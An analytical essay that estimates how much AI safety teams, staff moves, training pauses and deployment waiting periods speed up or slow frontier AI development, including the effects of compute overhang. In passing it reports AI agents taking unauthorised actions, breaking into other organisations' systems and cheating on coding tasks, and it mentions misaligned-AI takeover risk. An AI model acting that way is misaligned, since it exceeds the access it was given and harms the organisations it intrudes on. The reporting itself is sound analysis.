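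Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He thought his background made him especially well suited to help design Claude's character, which is a reason to think someone hired in his place would have done the job differently. He also suggests that people considering joining an organisation that does net harm start by assuming they will strengthen whatever it already does, unless their own work pushes hard enough in a better direction.

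The last entry, the other people a hire attracts, is the hardest to observe. As evidence, Amodei says many recruits told him they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants have to show they fit the company's culture, which gives them a reason to praise its practices whether or not these influenced them. Asking people who turned Anthropic down would be a useful check, since they have less reason to flatter it.

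A hire can also take someone away from work that slows AI down. Carlsmith is concerned that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. Some of those people might otherwise have worked for governments or campaigned for regulation. He accepts that he is adding to the problem, but he doesn't think outsiders are always better placed to promote restraint.

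### Moves in both directions

Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, joined DeepMind in October 2019. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for scaling up language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The memo may have made DeepMind more receptive to scaling, but GPT-3 would have been persuasive without it.

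Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's most famous capability researchers, moved into safety work in 2023 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build such systems and has raised billions of dollars. His co-leader, Jan Leike, left at about the same time to do similar safety work at Anthropic. Sutskever's departure created a new competitor, whereas Leike's changed the headcounts of two labs but not the field's total.

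People from safety-related organisations outside the labs have also founded start-ups. Epoch AI, for example, studies trends in AI and has many readers who worry about AI's risks. In 2025, researchers from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs.

Other staff leave labs to restrain them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later addressed a protest outside its headquarters. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. When someone like Coxon leaves, the lab loses a researcher and its opponents gain a speaker who has worked there.

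These cases show that people move in both directions, but we can't infer from them which direction is more common. Reporters cover founders and people who resign in protest, and seldom mention an engineer who transfers from evaluations to pretraining.

### The safety researchers who scaled up language models

In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that the main case for a harmful effect is that safety-motivated people helped train language models at all. He thinks this gives critics of people like him a better argument than RLHF does.

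Alec Radford's first GPT model, in 2018, had little to do with safety, but safety researchers were heavily involved in scaling up its successors. In a recorded conversation with Anthropic's other founders, Dario Amodei said that "the whole reason" for scaling the models up was that they weren't yet smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah added that the scaling work happened within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, partly because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would make people take them and their concerns seriously.

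In Hao's account, Radford then collected more data while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Amodei's teams also worked out "scaling laws", which predict how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued for going as fast as possible and delaying the release, so that OpenAI would have a lead over its competitors.

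How much this sped up AI depends on when someone else would have done it. Hao concludes that no other company put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. When GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't fully commit until ChatGPT alarmed them.

But other companies were already building larger models. Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Google announced a 540-billion-parameter model in April 2022, well before ChatGPT, but GPT-3 had already shown that scaling worked, so this is weaker evidence of what Google would have done alone. A lag of one to three years seems plausible.

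If the lag was 18 months, and having large language models early made the whole field 10 percent faster during that time, a later milestone would arrive

0.10 × 548 ≈ 55 days

sooner. The 10 percent is a guess, but it should be well above the 2 percent used earlier for RLHF, since large language models became the basis of the whole industry. The result is nearly four times the highest of the earlier estimates for RLHF, which supports Christiano's view of which argument is stronger.

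It is less clear that concern about safety caused the acceleration. Amodei was on a safety team, so by job title the work counts against safety teams, although most people would now call it capability research. He might have done something similar without his worries about AI. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. That goal was a good reason to build larger models, even for someone who had never thought about safety. His concern may have affected how OpenAI released GPT-3 more than whether he wanted to build it.

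### The founding of Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman also contributed. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 employees.

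Critics accuse these researchers of speeding up the race twice, first by scaling up GPT and then by starting a company to compete with OpenAI. The founders took their skills with them, so OpenAI's loss partly offset Anthropic's gain, and two labs that keep secrets from each other must each solve some of the same problems. But a second company could raise money that OpenAI would not have received, and it gave OpenAI a rival to beat. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies both to copy its good practices and to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he finds even the best current practices badly inadequate.

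Anthropic's early caution, by contrast, may have delayed the AI boom by a few months. The company had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off the boom. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier. But he also mentions evidence that some early investors thought it had committed to avoiding this, and he considers it plausible that their belief improved its standing with investors and safety-minded people. If so, a reputation for caution helped fund Anthropic, which later became much less cautious.

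Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that the comparison must include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many of its engineers would probably be building AI at other companies. Some early employees, however, might have stayed in universities or safety nonprofits, so Anthropic's founding may have turned them from safety researchers into builders of frontier AI. This group matters out of proportion to its size because it got the company started.

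### Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff

In his late November 2026 essay, Amodei announced a much larger move from capability work to safety, along with the delay to Anthropic's next training run. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff are leaving the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the same teams "for the indefinite future".

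Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the same figure and adds that several of the company's most senior capability leads are among those moving. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, also reports more than 100 but describes the transfer as a plan. All three relied on Amodei's essay, so they confirm what he announced but not how many people have moved.

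One hundred people are at most 2 percent of Anthropic's workforce, but many of its employees work in sales, law or other jobs that have little to do with capabilities. If the capability teams had 1,000 members, the transfer would remove a tenth of them. Progress would slow by less than a tenth, because the remaining staff would still have the same chips and could give more work to AI agents. If Anthropic's capability research became 3 percent slower for six months, the company would fall behind by

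0.03 × 183 ≈ 5.5 days.

If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of the field's progress, the field would lose about 1.4 days. The loss could be several times larger if the senior leads are hard to replace, or close to zero if Anthropic soon fills their old jobs.

Some of the transferred staff may also speed up AI in their new jobs. A reinforcement learning expert who works out why agents cheat could make the next agent more useful to customers, as in the earlier coding example. Security work, by contrast, is partly meant to stop thieves from copying Anthropic's models. A theft could give another developer months of progress at once, so preventing one would slow the field without making Anthropic's models more capable.

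### Where trainees end up

Training programmes come closer to providing a proper sample than stories about founders do. *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024) surveyed participants from the fellowship's first four rounds. Of the 72 who responded, 78 percent were doing alignment research or related work, and one (1.4 percent) was working on capabilities. Two more people in capability work responded too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three were doing pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. The category is loose, since the third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

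The 72 respondents were only 46 percent of the alumni, and about 85 didn't respond. People who had moved into capability work may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it. If a tenth of those who didn't respond had moved into capability work, that would add eight or nine people to the three known cases.

MATS's longer-run career records show a higher share in capability work, with about eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capability role. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a newer survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, but they chose to take part and were disproportionately successful or still involved with the programme. The survey also asked alumni what MATS had done for them, and the analysis treats their answers as personal opinions rather than estimates of the programme's effect.

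Even with eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS could have either sped up AI or slowed it down. Suppose a capability researcher speeds up AI ten times as much as a safety researcher does by accident. Nine alumni would then contribute 18 units of acceleration, 8 from the eight in safety and 10 from the one in capabilities. If two of the nine would have become capability researchers without MATS, and the others would have stayed out of AI, the total without MATS would have been 20, so the programme slowed AI slightly. If only one would have become a capability researcher, the total would have been 10, so the programme sped AI up.

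MATS could study its own effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in how many do capability work would probably come from the programme. Someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capability work. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, discusses how blurred the line between safety and capability work has become.

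People who run such programmes usually care about more than the pace of AI progress. One judgement from within MATS is that adding one typical safety researcher would make up for adding about 100 typical capability researchers, though an estimate of ten would not be unreasonable. A ratio of eight safety researchers to one capability researcher is far better than either estimate requires. Someone who wants AI development halted and thinks lab safety research achieves almost nothing would reject both estimates, and the career data can't show who is right.

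### Did concern about AI risk create the leading labs?

The largest claim about people is that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist because of efforts to get talented people to worry about AI. If that is true, those efforts could have affected the pace of AI progress far more than anything a safety team has done since.

The claim is strongest for Anthropic, given why its founders left OpenAI, and fairly strong for OpenAI too. Early in 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A few months later he told Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build it anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. They announced OpenAI that December.

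DeepMind is a weaker case. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had long worried about AI risk. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the institute now called MIRI, which today campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. But Hassabis had wanted to build general AI since he was young, and he might have found the money elsewhere.

The effects of the three foundings can't simply be added together. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so without DeepMind the other two companies might never have existed. The companies also depended on developments that didn't come from concern about AI risk, including better chips, the success of neural networks from 2012 and Google's invention of the transformer.

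If the first popular chatbot would have arrived two years later without these companies, and half of that lead lasted, the milestone would arrive a year sooner, compared with days or weeks for the techniques examined earlier. The two years are a guess, and Christiano found the ratio of one half plausible for a different case, so this calculation shows only the rough size of the claimed effect.

Habryka, who thinks ChatGPT greatly increased AI investment, finds it plausible but not obvious that building the safety community has done more harm than good so far. He argues that anyone who blames the community for the labs must count its benefits just as broadly. Its members warned about AI for years, visibly tried to solve the problem, and became people others turn to when deciding what to do about AI. Other defenders add that without the movement, the extra time would have been of little use,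 because fewer people would have been preparing.

Counting all of the safety movement's benefits and harms is fair when judging the movement as a whole. But most of the benefits concern how dangerous AI is when it arrives, so they don't reduce how much sooner it arrives. Lab safety teams also aren't responsible for all of the movement's benefits, or for the harm from founding the labs. An engineer who joins Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 didn't help found DeepMind in 2010. Investors with no special interest in AI risk now provide so much money that one more safety researcher probably affects the pace of AI much less than the early founders did.

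Habryka also thinks that averaging across recruitment efforts hides the most important difference between them. He expects them to do harm if they mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and to do good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A lab safety team doesn't clearly belong to either group, because its members may publish honest warnings about AI while their salaries and shares depend on selling it.

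## Estimating how much safety teams slow development

Outsiders rarely get clearer evidence of safety work holding a model back than they did in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model the next month in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

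The cancellation delayed a product, but it may have done little to delay more advanced AI. OpenAI kept what it had learned from building the model. If its researchers could still use the model internally, the company lost mainly the revenue and feedback that a release would have brought.

### How safety work slows a lab

Many labs have promised to test their models before releasing them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy it originally studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or automate AI research. As a model approaches a threshold, the company is supposed to protect it better against theft and add safeguards to the version it deploys. Safety work is then a condition of release, although the companies set these conditions themselves and can usually change them.

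The outside tests have been short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in 2025, and two to three weeks with o3. A lab can prepare other parts of a launch at the same time, so these tests probably delayed the releases by less time than they took. Failing a test causes a longer delay, because someone has to fix the model.

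Labs also pause training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its agents train. Product teams stopped developing new features while about 150 of their engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Stopping work on features delays products but affects AI research much less than stopping training does.

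Safety research uses chips that could have gone to capability research, even when nobody pauses anything. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of how a lab might divide its computing power: 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for systems that detect misuse, and 4 percent for research with minimal capability side effects. They count safety research with larger capability side effects as capability research.

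If this lab gave the last 4 percent to capability research, that research would have about 6 percent more compute. It would speed up by less than 6 percent, because research doesn't scale perfectly. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) suggests that 3.5 times as much compute might make research 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The lab would then be about 3 percent faster, and in a year it would gain

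0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days.

However, the loss may not keep growing by 11 days every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of AI capability as depending on how fast compute grows. Setting aside a fixed share of compute for safety leaves less for capability research but doesn't change how fast that remainder grows. A lab whose compute grows fivefold a year makes up a 6 percent shortfall in about 14 days, so in such a model it would end up that far behind and stay there.

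Safety research can also use chips that would otherwise have served customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research delays capabilities if it takes compute from capability research, but not if it takes it from customers. The lab in the model has a committed supply of compute, but a real company that served fewer customers would earn less and might have to buy fewer chips later.

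### How safety work removes obstacles

A safety team can delay a release or bring it forward, depending on what the company would have done without the team. Suppose a company holds back a model for 20 days while its safety team builds a safeguard. If the company would have required the safeguard anyway, and its other engineers would have needed 60 days to build it, the team has brought the release forward by 40 days. If the company would have released the model without any safeguard, the team has delayed the release by 20 days.

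The answer therefore depends on whether the company would have had the same rule without the team. If the chance of that is one in three, the average delay without the team is also 20 days, and the team has no net effect on the release date. Stricter laws and more demanding customers raise that chance, which makes a safety team's work more likely to speed up releases.

Safety work can also prevent accidents that would slow the company down. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have been no slower overall. If a safety team prevents an agent from breaking into another company, it also prevents the pause that would have followed. On this view, some of the pauses of 2026 happened because safety work had failed, so it would be misleading to count them as delays caused by safety teams.

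Delays may also reassure investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced its training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but the announcement evidently didn't make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. But Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

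### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

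Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable as a description of Anthropic's competitive position, since a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project's median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland reports, could also be right, because it measures the delay in reaching dangerous capabilities.

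The figure is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can still improve the models they have, run smaller experiments and work on better training methods. When the large run begins in January, it can use whatever they have found since November. They lose only the help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

A simple calculation gives a result of about the right size. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster than the old one does, having it six weeks later costs

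0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days.

The 6 percent figure is chosen to match the AI Futures Project's result and does not come from its model. If the new model would have made research 20 percent faster, the delay would set research back about 8 days. An improvement that large is possible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Even so, setting research back by anywhere near six weeks would require almost all useful research to stop.

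Anthropic may not have lost any time by pausing pretraining. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public statement. The risk of a whistleblower makes outright deception less likely, but a company can sincerely announce a pause that happens to come at a convenient time.

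### Waiting before using a new model for research

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the 60-to-90-day waiting period he wants the law to require. The rule covers each model that advances the frontier and restricts what a lab does with the model after training it. annawang (2026) recommends a similar rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. annawang prefers this to delaying the next round of training because methods improve while a lab waits to train, so the lab can jump ahead when it resumes.

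The AI Futures Project estimates the effect on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best people, so it can fully automate the work. Lifland and colleagues describe this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table lists the project's median delays to both milestones, along with the delays to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock calculated using the project's model.

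| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The 14-day figures are for a lab that keeps the rule throughout takeoff, the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Lifland assumes that from January 2027 the longer wait applies to every incremental improvement. If companies applied it only to major new models, they could keep using small upgrades immediately, and the delays would be shorter.

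A 14-day wait per model slows development much more than a single six-week training delay because the wait recurs. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before the company loses control, which would give 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström, a critic of Amodei's plan, generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers carry on with the previous model, so the waits can't simply be added together.

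The size of the modelled delays makes sense if the speed of research depends on the AI model that researchers are using. With a wait of L days, they always use the model they could otherwise have used L days earlier. If better models are making research 1 percent faster each day, a 14-day wait leaves research about 14 percent slower than it would have been, so each day of work loses about 0.14 days. Adding up these losses until the milestone gives, for fairly short waits,

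delay ≈ L × ln(v₁/v₀),

where v₀ is the speed of research when the rule begins, v₁ is its speed at the milestone and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose research is 2.7 times as fast by the time SAR arrives and 7.4 times as fast by the time TED-AI does. A 14-day wait then delays SAR by 14 × ln 2.7 ≈ 14 days and TED-AI by 14 × ln 7.4 ≈ 28 days. A 60-day wait delays them by about 60 and 120 days. These speed-ups are again chosen to fit, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the formula shows why the same rule delays a later milestone more. The faster research gets, the worse a 14-day-old assistant is compared with the newest one.

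Under the formula, the delays could also be more reliable than the forecasts they come from. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research has real value outside the lab. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of mid-2027. But if research still speeds up by the same factor along the way, the formula gives the same delay for a 14-day wait. The delay would be shorter if AI never speeds up research that much.

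Even the longer wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide in his earlier essay, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't achieve that. Limiting compute would probably do more. Larsen and Dean estimate that allowing labs to spend at most 15 percent of their compute on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosion in AI progress by about a year. Under the square-root rule, cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent roughly halves the speed of research from the first day. A waiting period slows research only a little at first and more as research accelerates, which is one reason *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining it with a compute cap.

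### Who should get the credit

Suppose Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of postponing its training run with its safety team and a 50 percent chance without it. If the postponement is worth 2.5 days, the team gets credit for

(0.8 − 0.5) × 2.5 ≈ 0.75 days.

The 50 percent is a guess, but the true figure shouldn't be close to zero. Amodei has worried about AI's risks for a decade, and he and his fellow executives could have decided to improve security without alignment researchers telling them to. Even a lab with no interest in AI risk would employ security engineers if it feared theft.

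Public pressure was growing too. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, a few days after a coalition declared that the company was not a safe lab. Lotz reports increasing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI. Amodei says the delay was proactive and that no safety or security incident caused it. That rules out an incident, but pressure from protesters, politicians and former employees could still explain the delay.

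OpenAI's cancelled release is stronger evidence of a safety team's influence, because the company's own researchers raised the concerns and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the decision. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations, and Parrack notes that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. After this bad publicity, a much weaker warning might have been enough to stop a release.

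Looking only at who made the final decision can also give the safety team too little credit. Its researchers may have spent years persuading executives to take safety problems seriously, writing the tests that the model failed, and briefing the officials who now want regulation. Internal records could show what executives were planning before the team gave its advice, which would be much better evidence than a public explanation written afterwards.

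### From one lab to the whole field

A delay at one lab postpones a milestone for the world only if that lab would have reached it first, and by no more than its lead over the next lab. If Anthropic would have been 10 days ahead of everyone else, a 3-day delay postpones the milestone by 3 days. If it would have been 1 day ahead, the same delay postpones it by 1 day. If a rival would have been first, Anthropic's delay has no direct effect on the date.

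Slowing one lab can also slow others, because labs learn from each other's products and publications, and a weaker leading model gives rivals less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (use as teachers for their own models) and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is about slowing all the American labs, since Chinese companies can still copy OpenAI if only Anthropic waits.

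Competition may make the effect larger or smaller. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, so if Anthropic fell behind, its rivals might feel less pressure. But a rival that sees a chance to overtake Anthropic may work faster. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei also thinks a company can encourage better practices from second place, which weakens one of the reasons for staying ahead.

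### Whether caution hands the lead to reckless labs

Some people who want more regulation argue that safety research can make things worse by slowing the more careful labs. Without a law, they say, only those labs adopt new safeguards that slow their work, so they fall behind the reckless ones. The gap then widens because more capable AI attracts more investment and helps with further research. They conclude that the first lab to reach the most dangerous capabilities is more reckless than the one that would have gotten there first without the safety research.

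The argument starts from the claim that labs with better AI make faster progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace supports this claim, and most forecasts of a rapid takeoff are based on it. But labs that are behind can copy the leader's methods, distil its models and hire its staff. Amodei writes that the leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which have much less compute. The Chinese labs' ability to keep up suggests that a lead doesn't automatically keep growing.

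The claim that safety standards slow a lab down is weaker. The six-week training delay sets a lab back by days, and a short test may not delay it at all. Reckless labs also have accidents, and OpenAI has lost more time to its setbacks than it would to most safety measures. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic, which considers itself careful, also had to pause training after its models broke into real systems. But a safeguard that prevents one long pause can easily save more time than it takes.

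The delays still add up for a lab that takes all these measures voluntarily. Based on the earlier figures, it might lose about 11 days a year from the compute it gives to safety research, 2 or 3 days from a training delay and, by the time SAR arrives, 14 days from the waiting period. The total is about four weeks, a substantial part of a lead of a few months.

The most important premise, uneven adoption, is true of some safety work but not all. A technique that stops coding agents from cheating makes them easier to sell, so even reckless labs have a strong reason to adopt it. Policies with capability thresholds have also spread to several companies, as METR's comparison shows, though writing a policy is easier than obeying it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this kind of imitation. Restraint that slows a lab down spreads less easily. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself, and Häggström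 criticises Amodei for being unwilling to wait 60 to 90 days unless competitors must too.

The argument also assumes that a reckless lab would be more dangerous in the lead than a careful one. That is hard to dispute for labs with the same technology, but halt advocates doubt that the careful labs are careful enough for the difference to matter much. If they are right, the main concern is how long the first dangerous system is delayed. Suppose a careful lab is two weeks ahead of a reckless one and slows down by four weeks. The first dangerous system then arrives two weeks later, but the reckless lab builds it. Someone who thinks either lab would lose control of the system would count this as two weeks gained, while someone who thinks the careful lab had a good chance of keeping control would much prefer the original date.

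## Judging whether a delay lasts or is made up later

While a lab pauses training, chip makers still sell faster chips, investors save up money, and researchers find better methods. If the lab can use all of this as soon as it resumes, it may soon catch up to where it would have been without the delay.

AI researchers use the term "overhang" for capability that developers could reach quickly once someone lifts a restraint or notices an overlooked method. A safety team can create an overhang by persuading a lab to postpone a training run or hold back a technique, and can use one up by showing what existing models can do. An overhang makes delays shorter than they appear. It can also compress years of progress into months, which leaves people less time to study each new level of AI.

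### Chips, money and unnoticed abilities

The most familiar overhang is unused computing power. Belrose (2023) pointed out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that most proposals for pausing AI would not stop work on better chips. Between 2006 and 2021, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could use the whole improvement on the day a pause ended.

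The number of chips also limits how many copies of a finished model people can run. A reader of an AI Impacts essay on overhangs estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight, so the training chips could have run roughly 1,250 copies. Rohin Shah, whom Conjecture quotes in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, gives a related reason to be sceptical of slowing AI down. He thinks a misaligned AI could take over more easily as stocks of chips grow and algorithms become more efficient.

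Unspent money can create an overhang too. Christiano would much rather see the first transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one. A field that spends only $1 billion on its largest runs can still quickly increase its spending tenfold, while one that already spends $10 billion has less room to do so.

But developers need time to turn money into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the time it takes to build. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing at its recent pace, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer building times would postpone that to about 2035. Developers would therefore probably take years to use up an overhang of money.

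Abilities that nobody has noticed can emerge much faster, because the model already exists. GPT-3.5 finished training months before the public saw what it could do through ChatGPT, and chain-of-thought prompting improved models' answers without retraining. This kind of overhang is limited by what the model learned in training. It is also the hardest kind to measure, because it consists of abilities nobody has found yet.

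### From full catch-up to none

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extreme cases. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and labs return to it as soon as a pause ends, so the delay disappears. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause permanently delays later progress by its full length. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

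The catch-up fraction, the share of a delay that faster progress later makes up, covers everything between these extremes:

lasting delay = (1 − catch-up fraction) × initial delay.

Suppose a safety team's warnings lead every lab to stop large training runs for 40 days. If the labs later make up 30 of those days, the catch-up fraction is 0.75, and the lasting delay is

(1 − 0.75) × 40 = 10 days.

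How much of a delay lasts depends on the milestone, because catching up takes time. If labs pause for 40 days and then work 5 percent faster than usual, they make up 10 days in the first 200 and 30 days in the first 600. A milestone they reach 200 days after the pause is therefore 30 days late, while one they reach 600 days after it is only 10 days late.

Some published figures already account for catch-up. For example, the AI Futures Project's median of 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's six-week training delay implies a catch-up fraction of about 0.94. Subtracting catch-up from the 2 to 3 days would count it twice.

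The formula also works for accelerations. If a team's technique uses up an overhang that would have sped up progress later, part of the acceleration is temporary. Christiano thinks that making AI look a year more advanced would shorten the overall timeline by only half a year, which is a catch-up fraction of 0.5.

AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had built up something like a hardware overhang and found no good examples, so history offers little guidance. One reader objected that the technologies it examined were mostly limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

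### How large could the jump be?

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) tried to calculate the size of the jump after a three-year pause on the largest training runs. The commenter assumed that three new generations of chips would each be four times as good as the last, a 64-fold gain, and that better algorithms would contribute another 64-fold. Developers would also be willing to spend eight times as much. The first run after the pause would then use

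64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 33,000

times as much effective compute as the last run before it.

This is far too high. Without any pause, effective compute that grows 14-fold a year would rise about 2,700-fold in three years, so the commenter's figures imply that pausing would put the field well ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nvidia also takes about two years, not one, to bring out each generation of the chips in the commenter's example. With Belrose's rate for chips, an eight-month doubling time for algorithms and the same eightfold rise in spending, the jump is

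2.3 × 22.6 × 8 ≈ 420.

If every doubling of effective compute is worth the same amount of progress, the catch-up fraction is the number of doublings in the jump divided by the number the field missed:

log(420) / log(2,700) ≈ 0.76.

The three-year pause would cause a lasting delay of about 9 months. But if algorithms improved at only half their usual rate during the pause and spending didn't grow, the jump would be 11-fold, the catch-up fraction would be 0.3, and the lasting delay would be about 25 months. The size of the lasting delay depends mostly on what happens to research and investment during the pause.

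*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that if labs couldn't do large training runs, they would want fewer chips, companies would invest less in making them, and fewer people would enter the field. It also argues that many steps in AI development have to happen in order, so labs couldn't do them all at once when the pause ended. The essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that a pause would leave other bottlenecks in place.

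Several commenters disagreed. Demand for AI chips would not collapse, because people also buy them to play games and to run existing models. One thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs, the only kind governments were likely to agree on, would create 90 percent of the overhang that critics feared. *We're not ready* also warns that after a partial pause that didn't cover algorithms, work done after pretraining or chip production, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused.

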